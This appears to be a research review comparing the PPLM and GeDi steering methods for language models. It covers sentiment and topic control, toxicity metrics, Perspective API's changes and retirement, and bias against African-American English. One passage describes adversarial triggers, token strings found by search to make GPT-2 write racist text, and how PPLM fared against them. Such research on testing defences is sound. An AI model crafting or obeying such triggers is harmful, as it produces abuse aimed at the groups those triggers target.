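Without steering, GPT2-XL scored 3.16 for positivity with greedy decoding and 2.89 with top-p sampling. GeDi moved the tone further than PPLM in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, positive text with greedy decoding, the annotators saw almost no difference (3.73 and 3.70). The classifier found the intended sentiment 20 percentage points more often with GeDi in that comparison, so the classifier's percentages alone would exaggerate GeDi's lead.

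The bottom row is the best evidence that contrasting the two codes works. When the guide wrote the text itself, annotators thought 61% of its continuations resembled film reviews. In one example, a scene of a character greeting two visitors became a review praising Jennifer Aniston's acting. When the same model guided GPT2-XL instead, fewer than 5% of the continuations resembled film reviews.

Steering toward a negative tone reduced quality somewhat. With greedy decoding, average fluency was 4.35 for the unsteered model, 4.06 for negative text and 4.43 for positive text. Negative texts also seemed less like books. Krause and colleagues' claim that GeDi's linguistic quality is on par with strong language models fits the positive texts better than the negative ones.

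The comparison was reasonably fair to PPLM. Krause and colleagues tried five step sizes to suit the larger base model, and they trained PPLM's classifier on a different set of film reviews after getting weaker results with the IMDb ones. But PPLM's guide was a single layer on top of GPT2-XL, while GeDi's was a whole language model with 345 million trained parameters. Some of GeDi's advantage may come from this larger guide rather than its steering method.

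In the announcement, Krause and colleagues also used the positive film-review guide on three openings that had led GPT-2 to write biased text about a Saudi airline passenger, a Muslim woman and Black communities. All three steered continuations were friendly. These are selected examples, and text with a positive tone can still be biased.

### Topics, including new ones

A topic such as sport has no natural opposite to use as an anti-control code, so Krause and colleagues trained the guide on news articles labelled either "true" with the right topic or "false" with a randomly chosen wrong one. To steer toward sport, GeDi runs the guide once with "true sports" and once with "false sports".

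The topic is an ordinary word in the label, so a user can replace it with a word that was never used as a label in training. To test this, Krause and colleagues trained four guides on news articles about world affairs, sport, business and science, leaving a different topic out of each guide's training. They then used a separate classifier to measure how often the steered text was on topic.

| Topic | GPT2-XL alone | GeDi, topic in training | GeDi, topic left out | Guide writing the text itself, topic left out |
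|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 22% | 72% | 30% | 28% |
| Sport | 6% | 91% | 62% | 12% |
| Business | 4% | 55% | 36% | 10% |
| Science | 68% | 83% | 84% | 50% |

GeDi did much better than the unsteered model on sport and business, even when the guide had not been trained on those labels. This is probably because the guide started out as GPT-2, which had already learned what the words meant. The improvement on world news was small, perhaps because "world" is a vague name for a topic. The science result is weaker evidence of steering, since the classifier already put 68% of the unsteered texts in that category.

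Like PPLM, GeDi doesn't check facts. In one example, Krause and colleagues steered GPT-2 toward history with a guide trained only on science, sport and business. GPT-2 wrote a fluent news report that said Richard II was descended from Henry VIII, who was born about 90 years after Richard's death.

### What each method needs from the base model

Because GeDi needs only next-token probabilities, Krause and colleagues could use it on GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. Their program sent the text so far, received the log probabilities of up to 100 likely next tokens, and reweighted them with the guide's scores. It then chose one token, added it to the text and repeated the process.

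This made GPT-3's output less toxic, but the program had to give every token outside the top 100 a probability of zero, so the guide could only influence the choice among those 100. Krause and colleagues raised ω from 30 to 90 to compensate. Generating text this way also takes a separate request for each token and works only if the provider returns the probabilities.

PPLM can't work through such an API because it needs the model's weights to compute gradients, and Krause and colleagues thought it would have been far too slow for GPT-3 even with full access. The trade site OODA Loop later reprinted the Hugging Face post on red-teaming in full, including its mistaken suggestion that PPLM could guide GPT-3.

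GeDi requires the guide and the base model to divide text into the same tokens. The program multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, so each position must stand for the same token in both. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary, so a guide built from GPT-2 could steer either of them, but a base model with a different vocabulary needs a new guide. PPLM's classifiers are even less portable because each one takes the hidden states of a particular base model as input, though PPLM's word lists need no retraining.

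GeDi has done less well in more recent tests with other base models. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) tested it on two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. They asked for text at one of three reading levels and used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. GeDi reached the right level in 39% of cases with the larger model and 38% with the smaller, when guessing would give about 33%. For politeness, also with three categories, it reached 22% and 16%, compared with 57% and 49% for just asking for the style in the prompt.

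An and colleagues compared GeDi with their own method, which has no second model. It counts words in labelled texts to find those typical of each style, then raises their logits whenever they are already plausible under the base model. With the larger Llama model, this gave the right reading level in 85% of cases and the right politeness in 77%. Both methods change next-token probabilities, so GeDi's poor results probably come from its guide or its settings rather than from that general approach. The settings may be part of the problem, since the best value of ω ranged from 30 to 150 in the original experiments.

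## How toxicity is measured, and how far the two methods reduced it

Much of the research on toxic output since 2020 uses RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings for a language model to continue, and Perspective API, a classifier that scores the continuations. Krause and colleagues used both to test GeDi. The PPLM paper came out before RealToxicityPrompts, so Dathathri and colleagues relied on a few human raters. Other researchers later tested PPLM with both resources.

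### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched Perspective API in 2017 to detect abusive comments. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. The API gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's instructions to labellers were looser and counted a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to make people leave.

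The score estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how toxic it is. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) explains that a text scoring 0.7 is judged more likely to be toxic than one scoring 0.5, but is not necessarily more severe. A mild but unmistakable insult can therefore score higher than a veiled threat. Researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

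Even when read as a probability, the score can overstate the chance that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, while most real text is harmless. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset, the odds are 7 to 3. In a collection where only 5% of texts are toxic, the same evidence would give odds of about 1 to 8, or an 11% chance.

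*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) compared the API's scores with the researchers' own judgements. The two agreed on 88% of 100 web documents and on 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2. Jigsaw had trained the API's classifier on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, so its worse performance on machine-written text isn't surprising.

### Two metrics based on the worst continuation

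To build their collection, Gehman and colleagues took sentences from an open copy of the web text used to train GPT-2. They scored the sentences with Perspective API and kept 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, which made toxic sentences much more common than they are online. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. When they scored the prompts separately, 21,744 were toxic and 77,272 were not.

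In the standard test, a model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API scores each continuation without the prompt. Welbl and colleagues noted that 20 tokens may be too few to judge, and that stopping at a fixed length can cut a harmless word down to a rude one. They repeated their tests with longer texts and found broadly similar results.

Gehman and colleagues introduced two metrics. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation counts as toxic. The table shows invented scores for three prompts with four continuations each.

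| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Highest score | Any above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.15 | 0.60 | Yes |
| B | 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.45 | No |
| C | 0.80, 0.70, 0.90, 0.20 | 0.90 | Yes |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.60 + 0.45 + 0.90) / 3, or 0.65. Two of the three prompts have at least one toxic continuation, so the toxicity probability is 67%. Both figures are well above the averages across all twelve continuations, where the mean score is 0.38 and four (33%) are toxic.

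Both metrics rise with the number of continuations, because another continuation can raise a prompt's highest score but can never lower it. With only the first continuation of each prompt, the expected maximum toxicity in the example would be 0.32 and the toxicity probability 33%. If each continuation of a prompt has a chance *q* of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation among *k* is

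1 − (1 − q)^k

If each continuation has a 3% chance (*q*) of being toxic, the chance of getting at least one toxic continuation is 26% for 10 continuations and 53% for 25. GPT-2's toxicity probability over 25 continuations was 0.48 for non-toxic prompts and 0.88 for toxic ones. About half of the non-toxic prompts therefore led to toxic text at least once in 25 attempts, which can happen even if only a few percent of the continuations are toxic.

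### The original PPLM test

Dathathri and colleagues asked four volunteers to label texts generated with and without steering as toxic or not. Some texts began with an ordinary one-word prompt naming an ethnic or religious group. PPLM reduced the share of toxic texts from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but the share rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". These percentages correspond to 50 texts per prompt, so the increase was one text. Across the three prompts, 15 of 150 texts were toxic without steering and 10 of 150 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

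The other texts began with adversarial triggers, strings of tokens that a search program had selected because they made GPT-2 write racist text. On average, 63.6% of the continuations were toxic without steering and 4.6% were toxic with PPLM. This drop is far too large to be due to chance, but the program had optimised the triggers against the unsteered model, so they depend on that model's exact calculations. PPLM changes those calculations at every token, which may account for some of the improvement regardless of which attribute it was steering toward.

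Dathathri and colleagues did not report checking this by steering toward a harmless topic instead. They also did not report searching for new triggers against the steered model, which would show whether PPLM works against an attacker who knows about it. The result therefore shows only that PPLM defeats triggers made for plain GPT-2.

### The original GeDi tests

Krause and colleagues also looked for prompts that provoke toxic text, but theirs were in ordinary English. They started with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that had Perspective scores between 0.3 and 0.5 and that a second classifier rated as non-toxic. Unsteered GPT2-XL continued each one 32 times, and the researchers kept the 100 prompts whose continuations the second classifier rated most toxic on average. Three annotators then judged the continuations from each version of the models.

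| Version | Toxic, according to annotators | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, greedy | 60% | 4.32 |
| GPT2-XL with GeDi, greedy | 27% | 4.47 |
| GPT2-XL with PPLM, greedy | 28% | 4.41 |
| GPT2-XL, top-p | 49% | 4.10 |
| GPT2-XL with GeDi, top-p | 16% | 4.07 |
| GPT2-XL with PPLM, top-p | 30% | 4.19 |
| GPT-3, greedy | 57% | 4.32 |
| GPT-3 with GeDi, greedy | 21% | 4.23 |

GeDi and PPLM reduced toxicity about equally with greedy decoding, and GeDi reduced it more with sampling. Neither made the text noticeably less fluent. But the researchers' choice of prompts may exaggerate the benefit. They chose the prompts that led unsteered GPT2-XL to produce the most toxic text, and they trained the second classifier on the same collection of comments as GeDi's guide. The prompts therefore tended to produce the kind of toxicity that the guide had learned to recognise. The GPT-3 result is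 stronger evidence in this respect, because the researchers did not use GPT-3 to choose the prompts and GeDi still reduced its toxicity by more than half.

Krause and colleagues also ran an automatic test with 5,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Greedy decoding produces only one continuation per prompt, so the toxicity probability is the share of continuations that scored above 0.5.

| Version, greedy | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
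|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| GPT2-XL with GeDi | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| GPT2-XL with PPLM | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| GPT-3 with GeDi | 0.69 | 0.01 |

GeDi reduced toxic continuations by about four fifths for non-toxic prompts, but by only about one seventh for toxic prompts. In the human test, which used 100 prompts with borderline Perspective scores, the reduction fell between these two. GeDi seems to help least when the prompt is already toxic, perhaps because the base model assigns very little probability to non-toxic continuations of such prompts.

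The paper's table shows identical results for unsteered GPT2-XL and unsteered GPT-3, including the standard deviations of their scores. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. If it is an error, the size of GeDi's effect on one of the two models is uncertain.

### Three independent tests

Gehman and colleagues tested PPLM on the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. PPLM reduced the toxicity probability from 0.88 to 0.49 for toxic prompts and from 0.48 to 0.17 for non-toxic ones. Blocking a list of offensive words reduced it only to 0.81 and 0.43, and further training on non-toxic web text reduced it to 0.59 and 0.23.

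Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind used a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a different collection of web text. For toxic prompts, PPLM lowered the model's toxicity probability only from 0.87 to 0.76. Dathathri, the first author of the PPLM paper, was one of Welbl's co-authors, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the weaker result.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared PPLM and GeDi with their own method, DExperts, which steers with two extra language models. They tested GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on non-toxic prompts only. PPLM barely lowered the toxicity probability, from 0.520 to 0.518. GeDi lowered it to 0.217, but average perplexity rose from 25 to 60, which suggests much less natural text. The largest version of DExperts lowered the toxicity probability to 0.128, with a perplexity of 32.

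The table compares these results with the sampled texts in the GeDi paper. Each figure is a toxicity probability.

| Test | Base model | Prompts | Continuations per prompt | Unsteered | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million | Toxic | 25 (PPLM: 10) | 0.88 | 0.49 | – |
| Welbl and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Toxic | 25 | 0.87 | 0.76 | – |
| Krause and colleagues | GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion | Toxic | 10 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
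| Gehman and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million | Non-toxic | 25 (PPLM: 10) | 0.48 | 0.17 | – |
| Welbl and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Non-toxic | 25 | 0.44 | 0.25 | – |
| Krause and colleagues | GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion | Non-toxic | 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, 774 million | Non-toxic | 25 | 0.520 | 0.518 | 0.217 |

### Why the results disagree

PPLM's best result is partly due to its smaller number of continuations. Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 per prompt with PPLM because it was so slow, compared with 25 for unsteered GPT-2. Generating fewer continuations lowers the toxicity probability even if steering has no effect.

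By the formula above, if all toxic prompts were equally likely to lead to toxic text, a toxicity probability of 88% over 25 continuations would mean that 8% of continuations were toxic, and the probability over 10 continuations would be 57%. Some prompts are more likely to do so than others, which raises the figure for 10 continuations, so unsteered GPT-2 would have scored between 57% and 88%. PPLM's 49% is therefore still an improvement, of between 8 and 39 percentage points, a range that includes the 11 points Welbl and colleagues found. For non-toxic prompts, the same calculation gives an improvement of 6 to 31 points, and Welbl and colleagues found 19. The results of the two tests may therefore differ much less than their headline figures do.

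The size of the base model may also matter. On toxic prompts, PPLM had only a small effect on the two largest models, which have 1.4 and 1.5 billion parameters. A step size that suits a small model may be too weak or too strong for a large one, and each research group had to choose its own settings. But no test varied only the model's size, so its effect remains uncertain.

The settings Liu and colleagues used are the most likely explanation for PPLM's small effect in their test, since PPLM reduced the toxicity probability for non-toxic prompts by at least 40% in the other three tests. They retrained PPLM's classifier for the larger model, but they tried several step sizes and numbers of updates on only 20 prompts. They chose a step size of 0.20, ten times the published value for detoxification, though the two values may not be directly comparable because the published settings don't suit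 the default models in PPLM's released code. Their test used only 1,000 prompts, but that is enough to rule out chance as the explanation.

Those samples are small because PPLM is slow. At the speed Liu and colleagues measured, generating 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts would take a graphics processor more than 70 days.

GeDi's results also differ between the two papers that tested it. Krause and colleagues reported a toxicity probability of 0.04 over 10 continuations of non-toxic prompts, while Liu and colleagues found 0.217 over 25. The extra continuations could raise the first figure to at most 0.10, so they can't explain the whole gap. Liu and colleagues appear to have tested the 2020 version of GeDi, because their settings include a filtering threshold that the published version dropped. They also sampled with a repetition penalty of 1.2, whereas Krause and colleagues used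 1.05 for sampling and 1.2 for greedy decoding. A stronger penalty pushes the model toward less likely words, so it may account for some of the rise in perplexity.

The GeDi paper reports a puzzling result for unsteered GPT2-XL, which produced toxic text for 98% of toxic prompts within 10 attempts. Smaller GPT-2 did so for a lower share of prompts even with 25 attempts, yet GPT2-XL's result for non-toxic prompts was unremarkable. This could be because Perspective API scored the prompt together with the continuation, so that a toxic prompt raised every score. That is only a guess, since Krause and colleagues describe the scores as those of the continuations. If it is right, their automatic test understates how much GeDi improved the text after toxic prompts.

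### Discarding bad continuations

Rejection sampling, a much simpler method, did better than PPLM in the DeepMind test. A program generates ordinary text, scores it with a classifier and tries again if the score is bad. Welbl and colleagues allowed up to four attempts for each continuation. They kept the first one that their own classifier scored below 0.01, or the one with the lowest score if none did. To avoid using the same classifier for selection and evaluation, they used Perspective API only for the evaluation.

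| Version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PPLM and rejection sampling | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Trained on strictly filtered text | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Filtered training and rejection sampling | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Filtered training, rejection sampling and PPLM | 0.08 | 0.01 |

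Rejection sampling alone reduced the toxicity probability for toxic prompts by 56 percentage points, compared with 11 for PPLM. It also took much less computation than PPLM, requiring at most four ordinary generations plus running the classifier. Adding PPLM to rejection sampling lowered toxicity slightly further, but with a model trained on filtered data, adding it to rejection sampling left the toxicity probability unchanged.

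The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of steering, because the two methods used different classifiers. PPLM's classifier was a single layer on top of the base model, while rejection sampling used BERT, a separate language model that Welbl and colleagues fine-tuned on a large set of comments. A better classifier might have improved PPLM's results too.

Rejection sampling also depends on the base model producing acceptable text fairly often. Suppose half of the base model's continuations of a very hostile prompt are toxic and the classifier never makes a mistake. All four attempts would be toxic in 1 of 16 cases, and the chance of at least one toxic result among 25 continuations selected this way would be 80%. If only 10% of the base model's continuations were toxic, that chance would be about 0.25%. Steering could in principle help with such hostile prompts by making acceptable text more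 likely, and the small gain from adding PPLM to rejection sampling is consistent with this. A chatbot that uses rejection sampling also has to finish a reply before showing any of it.

Neither Krause and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues included rejection sampling in their toxicity tests, which would have meant generating a few texts and keeping the least toxic. Their results therefore show that GeDi produces less toxic text than the unsteered model, but not whether it does better than rejection sampling.

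### How changes to Perspective API affect old results

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API several times without giving each version a number that researchers could cite, so the same text can receive different scores in different years. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper's text calls this a 49% reduction, but the counts give 46%.)

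Many of the changes look like corrections. For example, the toxicity score of the prompt "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The original set of toxic prompts therefore included much harmless text. However, 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic, and scores rose most for prompts that contain slurs or swear words.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the continuations that earlier researchers had released, including those from PPLM and GeDi. The scores fell, but PPLM and GeDi kept nearly the same positions relative to unsteered GPT-2. Rescoring did change how UDDIA, a newer steering method, compared with its competitors. Months earlier, the UDDIA paper had reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% for the method, which fell to 23.6% with the new scores. But the paper had taken its competitors' scores from older work, and UDDIA looked worse against them once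 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything together. HELM, a benchmark that ranks many language models, had the same problem because it scored models at different times, as they were added. Rescoring moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd.

Comparisons within one paper are therefore safer than comparisons between papers, as long as the researchers scored all the texts at about the same time. Welbl and colleagues, for example, copied the GPT-2 results from Gehman and colleagues into their own table, so PPLM's scores of 0.49 on GPT-2 and 0.76 on their own model may differ partly because the classifier changed. The fall from 0.87 to 0.76 on their own model doesn't have this problem.

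### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API is in its last month of service. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026 and offers no help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen because AI has become more capable. It stopped accepting new access requests after February 2026.

No single classifier has taken its place. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed four alternatives:

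- Detoxify is an open classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it largely inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers 7 languages, compared with 18 for Perspective API.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts harmful text into 13 categories. Like Perspective API, it can change without researchers being able to keep using the old version.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models with downloadable weights, made by Meta and Google. They judge text by a written policy supplied in the prompt, so results depend on who writes the policy and how.

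Some researchers also use a general-purpose language model to judge toxicity, as An and colleagues did when they tested GeDi. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them. They also want researchers who use a language model this way to publish its prompt and settings.

To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These will help researchers check old results, but they don't cover text that a model writes in 2027. Researchers comparing a new method with PPLM or GeDi will have to score the old and new texts with the same new classifier. They can still do this for many of the results above, because Gehman and colleagues and Liu and colleagues released the continuations.

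## What a toxicity guide misses and what it wrongly suppresses

The tests of PPLM and GeDi measured how much toxic text the two methods removed, but not how much harmless text they also removed or how much harmful text the guides missed. A guide can make both mistakes because it learns which words and spellings tend to go with the label "toxic", and these only roughly indicate whether a text is hurtful.

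### How harmless words come to count as toxic

People often insult minority groups online, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 toxic comments and 9,000 harmless ones, and "gay" appears in 5% of the toxic comments (50) and 0.5% of the harmless ones (45). A classifier that relied on this word alone would estimate a 53% chance of toxicity for any comment containing it, including "My gay cousin got married", compared with 10% for the average comment.

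Much of the problem with dialect comes from the labels. African-American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with its own grammar and pronunciation. Labellers who don't know it often mistake it for rudeness. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which tweets in AAE were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled "offensive". Labellers called fewer of the AAE tweets offensive when Sap's team told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

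The bias appears in more than one collection. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. The classifiers tended to label AAE as abusive at substantially higher rates than standard American English. Welbl and colleagues found a similar bias in Perspective API, which gave 27.9% of AAE tweets a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in "white-aligned" English, the variety more typical of white Americans.

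GeDi's comparison of two codes can't correct this, because it cancels out only vocabulary that is equally common in toxic and non-toxic training texts. In the example above, "gay" is ten times as common in toxic comments. If the guide learned that ratio and the earlier text fitted both codes equally well, "gay" would score 0.44 as the tenth token of a passage, while a neutral word would score 0.5. With GeDi's usual exponent of 30, this small difference divides the probability of "gay" relative to the neutral word by about 39. PPLM can have the same effect through its classifier's gradients.

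### What steering does to African-American English

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested whether steered models inherit this bias in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four methods to the medium-sized GPT-2: PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic comments, and a form of rejection sampling that generated ten texts and kept the least toxic. All four relied on the same collection of labelled comments.

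In their first test, Xu and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on tweets that Perspective API had rated non-toxic. Some were in African American English (AAE), some were versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, and 1,000 others mentioned minority identities. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on those that mentioned minority identities.

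GeDi made the difference between dialects much larger. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English. With strong steering, it was almost 400 times as high. Xu and colleagues had to use an exponent of 0.3 for their main comparison because GeDi's default of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite, so these figures don't describe GeDi at its normal strength. Perplexity can become this high if steering almost rules out even a few of the words in a tweet, so it is a more reliable measure of the bias's direction than of how much a user would notice.

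In the second test, Xu and colleagues had each model continue the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 white-aligned tweets for 30 tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each steered continuation with one from plain GPT-2. All four methods made the text less toxic, but more than 80% of crowdworkers found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt. Quality was consistently lower for AAE prompts. For example, crowdworkers preferred GeDi to plain GPT-2 on relevance half as often for AAE prompts as for white-aligned ones.

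Krause and colleagues found almost no loss of fluency when they used GeDi to reduce toxicity, but their prompts came from web pages. Xu and colleagues think that part of the loss in their own test came from training the guides on comments and then applying them to tweets. That mismatch can't easily explain the difference between the dialects, since both sets of prompts were tweets. The crowdworkers may have judged AAE less reliably if they didn't know the dialect, a weakness that Xu and colleagues also blame for the biased labels.

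All four methods showed the bias, so Xu and colleagues concluded that it came from the labelled data rather than from any particular method. They warned that speakers of AAE might have to switch to another variety of English to get good results. They also cited Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Text about minority groups

Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models trained on filtered text. They used Perspective API to remove web documents that scored above a threshold, then trained a new 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. They measured the models' average loss per token on Wikipedia sentences about different groups and on tweets in two dialects.

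The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering increased both losses, but the increase was larger for female actors. Among ethnic groups, the loss increased most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. The loss also increased more for African American English than for white-aligned English, which the unfiltered model already predicted better (4.77 against 5.53). These results are for filtered training data, so they don't show how large the effect would be with PPLM or GeDi.

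A small change in loss doesn't rule out bias, however. Welbl and colleagues proved this for rejection sampling. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of *n* tokens can rise by no more than

−ln(ε) / n

per token. Suppose a badly biased filter rejects all but one in 100 million texts about female actors. A model with this filter would almost never write about them, but its loss on a 100-token text about one would increase by at most 0.18 per token. Choosing the best of four texts raised the loss by at most 0.13 for any group that Welbl and colleagues tested, which therefore says little about whether their filter was biased.

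### High scores that people disagreed with

Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate 300 continuations from each setting. They included more high-scoring continuations than would occur naturally, then adjusted the averages to compensate. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each text. Average human ratings fell along with average Perspective scores across the methods, so detoxification did make the text less toxic.

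The individual scores were less reliable. Raters found far fewer toxic continuations among those scoring above 0.75 than expected from their scores, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest measures, most of the remaining high-scoring texts were false positives. For example, Perspective API gave 0.90 to a description of a beer with fennel pollen and 0.95 to an advertisement for music lessons.

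Many high-scoring texts mentioned minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the unfiltered model's continuations but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered text, the word appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5. One researcher checked 50 continuations and judged 34% to be toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear.

Detoxification makes a toxicity score less informative because it removes the toxic texts that classifiers recognise most easily. Suppose a base model writes 100 toxic texts, and the classifier flags 80 of them, misses 20, and also flags 20 harmless texts.

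| | Before detoxification | After detoxification |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 80 | 5 |
| Harmless but flagged | 20 | 10 |
| Toxic but missed | 20 | 20 |
| Total flagged | 100 | 15 |
| Total toxic | 100 | 25 |

Detoxification cuts the number of flagged texts by 85% but the number of toxic texts by only 75%. The share of flags that are correct drops from 80% to a third. A developer who continued detoxifying until the classifier flagged nothing would suppress another ten harmless texts and still have the 20 toxic ones that the classifier missed.

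Welbl and colleagues' results fit this explanation for filtering but not for PPLM. The correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores fell from 0.49 for the unfiltered model to 0.30 with the strictest training filter, and to 0.17 when they added rejection sampling. With PPLM alone, it was 0.59. PPLM also reduced the scores least on toxic prompts, so it may have left more of the obvious cases, on which human ratings and Perspective scores agree.

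Automatic scores also exaggerated the difference between dialects. When the unfiltered model continued AAE tweets, the toxicity probability was 0.72, compared with 0.59 for white-aligned tweets. Human raters saw almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10. The raters scored only 100 texts per group, so a small real difference could have gone unnoticed.

Welbl and colleagues' raters did not find that detoxification made text noticeably harder to understand, less grammatical or less consistent with the prompt. For these ratings, the study used web text as prompts and discarded PPLM's most repetitive output, which may explain why the result seems to contradict Xu and colleagues. Steering may therefore do little visible damage to typical text but still damage text in a minority dialect.

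### Prejudice in polite words

A next-token guide works best when the harm depends on one recognisable word. Suppose a base model has written "He's from the next village, so count the" and its candidates for the next word are "spoons" (50%), "days" (30%) and "votes" (20%). "Spoons" would imply that people from the next village are thieves, but the word itself is harmless in almost any comment. The guide would therefore give all three candidates about the same score and leave their probabilities almost unchanged. A classifier that reads the finished sentence has more context, but it would need to have learned from similar insinuations.

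Researchers call this kind of prejudice implicit hate when it targets a protected group. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including Perspective API and OpenAI's, with more than five million queries. All five missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. They also wrongly flagged replies that argued against hate, as well as slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the other three.

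Sabadin and colleagues measured both errors in five open systems. They used HateCheck, a public set of short test sentences that includes hateful statements without slurs or profanity and harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. The table shows the results for English.

| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed | Ability to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
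| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

The last column shows, for the four learned systems, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen look-alike. The keyword list gives no scores, so the column shows its average accuracy on the two groups instead. Guessing would give 0.5 on either measure, and human annotators had an average accuracy of 0.99.

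The toxicity classifier is the most similar of the five to the guides in PPLM and GeDi, and it did little better than guessing. Changing its threshold wouldn't help much, because a lower one would catch more hate only by flagging more harmless sentences. The newer guard models, which are language models trained to check text for safety, separated hateful from harmless sentences much better in English. In Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, all three scored below 0.6.

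The test is limited because its sentences are artificial and developers built the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, not to find hate speech. All three researchers have roles at Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in showing that judging text by its vocabulary doesn't work.

### Agreement, false claims and dangerous advice

A reply can also be harmful because of what it agrees with. *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied 2,000 Reddit conversations and found that people agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of inoffensive ones, perhaps because those who disagreed mostly didn't reply. Chatbots trained on such conversations also agreed more often with offensive comments than with inoffensive ones.

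Baheti and colleagues then tried to make DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations, less offensive. They fine-tuned one copy on inoffensive replies and another on replies that were inoffensive and neutral toward the previous comment. They compared these with Blender, a Facebook chatbot fine-tuned on polite conversations. They had each model reply to 500 conversations that ended with an offensive comment, then used classifiers to evaluate the replies.

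| Model | Offensive replies | Replies that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 29.6% | 13.8% |
| DialoGPT, inoffensive replies | 16.0% | 18.4% |
| DialoGPT, inoffensive and neutral replies | 18.2% | 9.0% |
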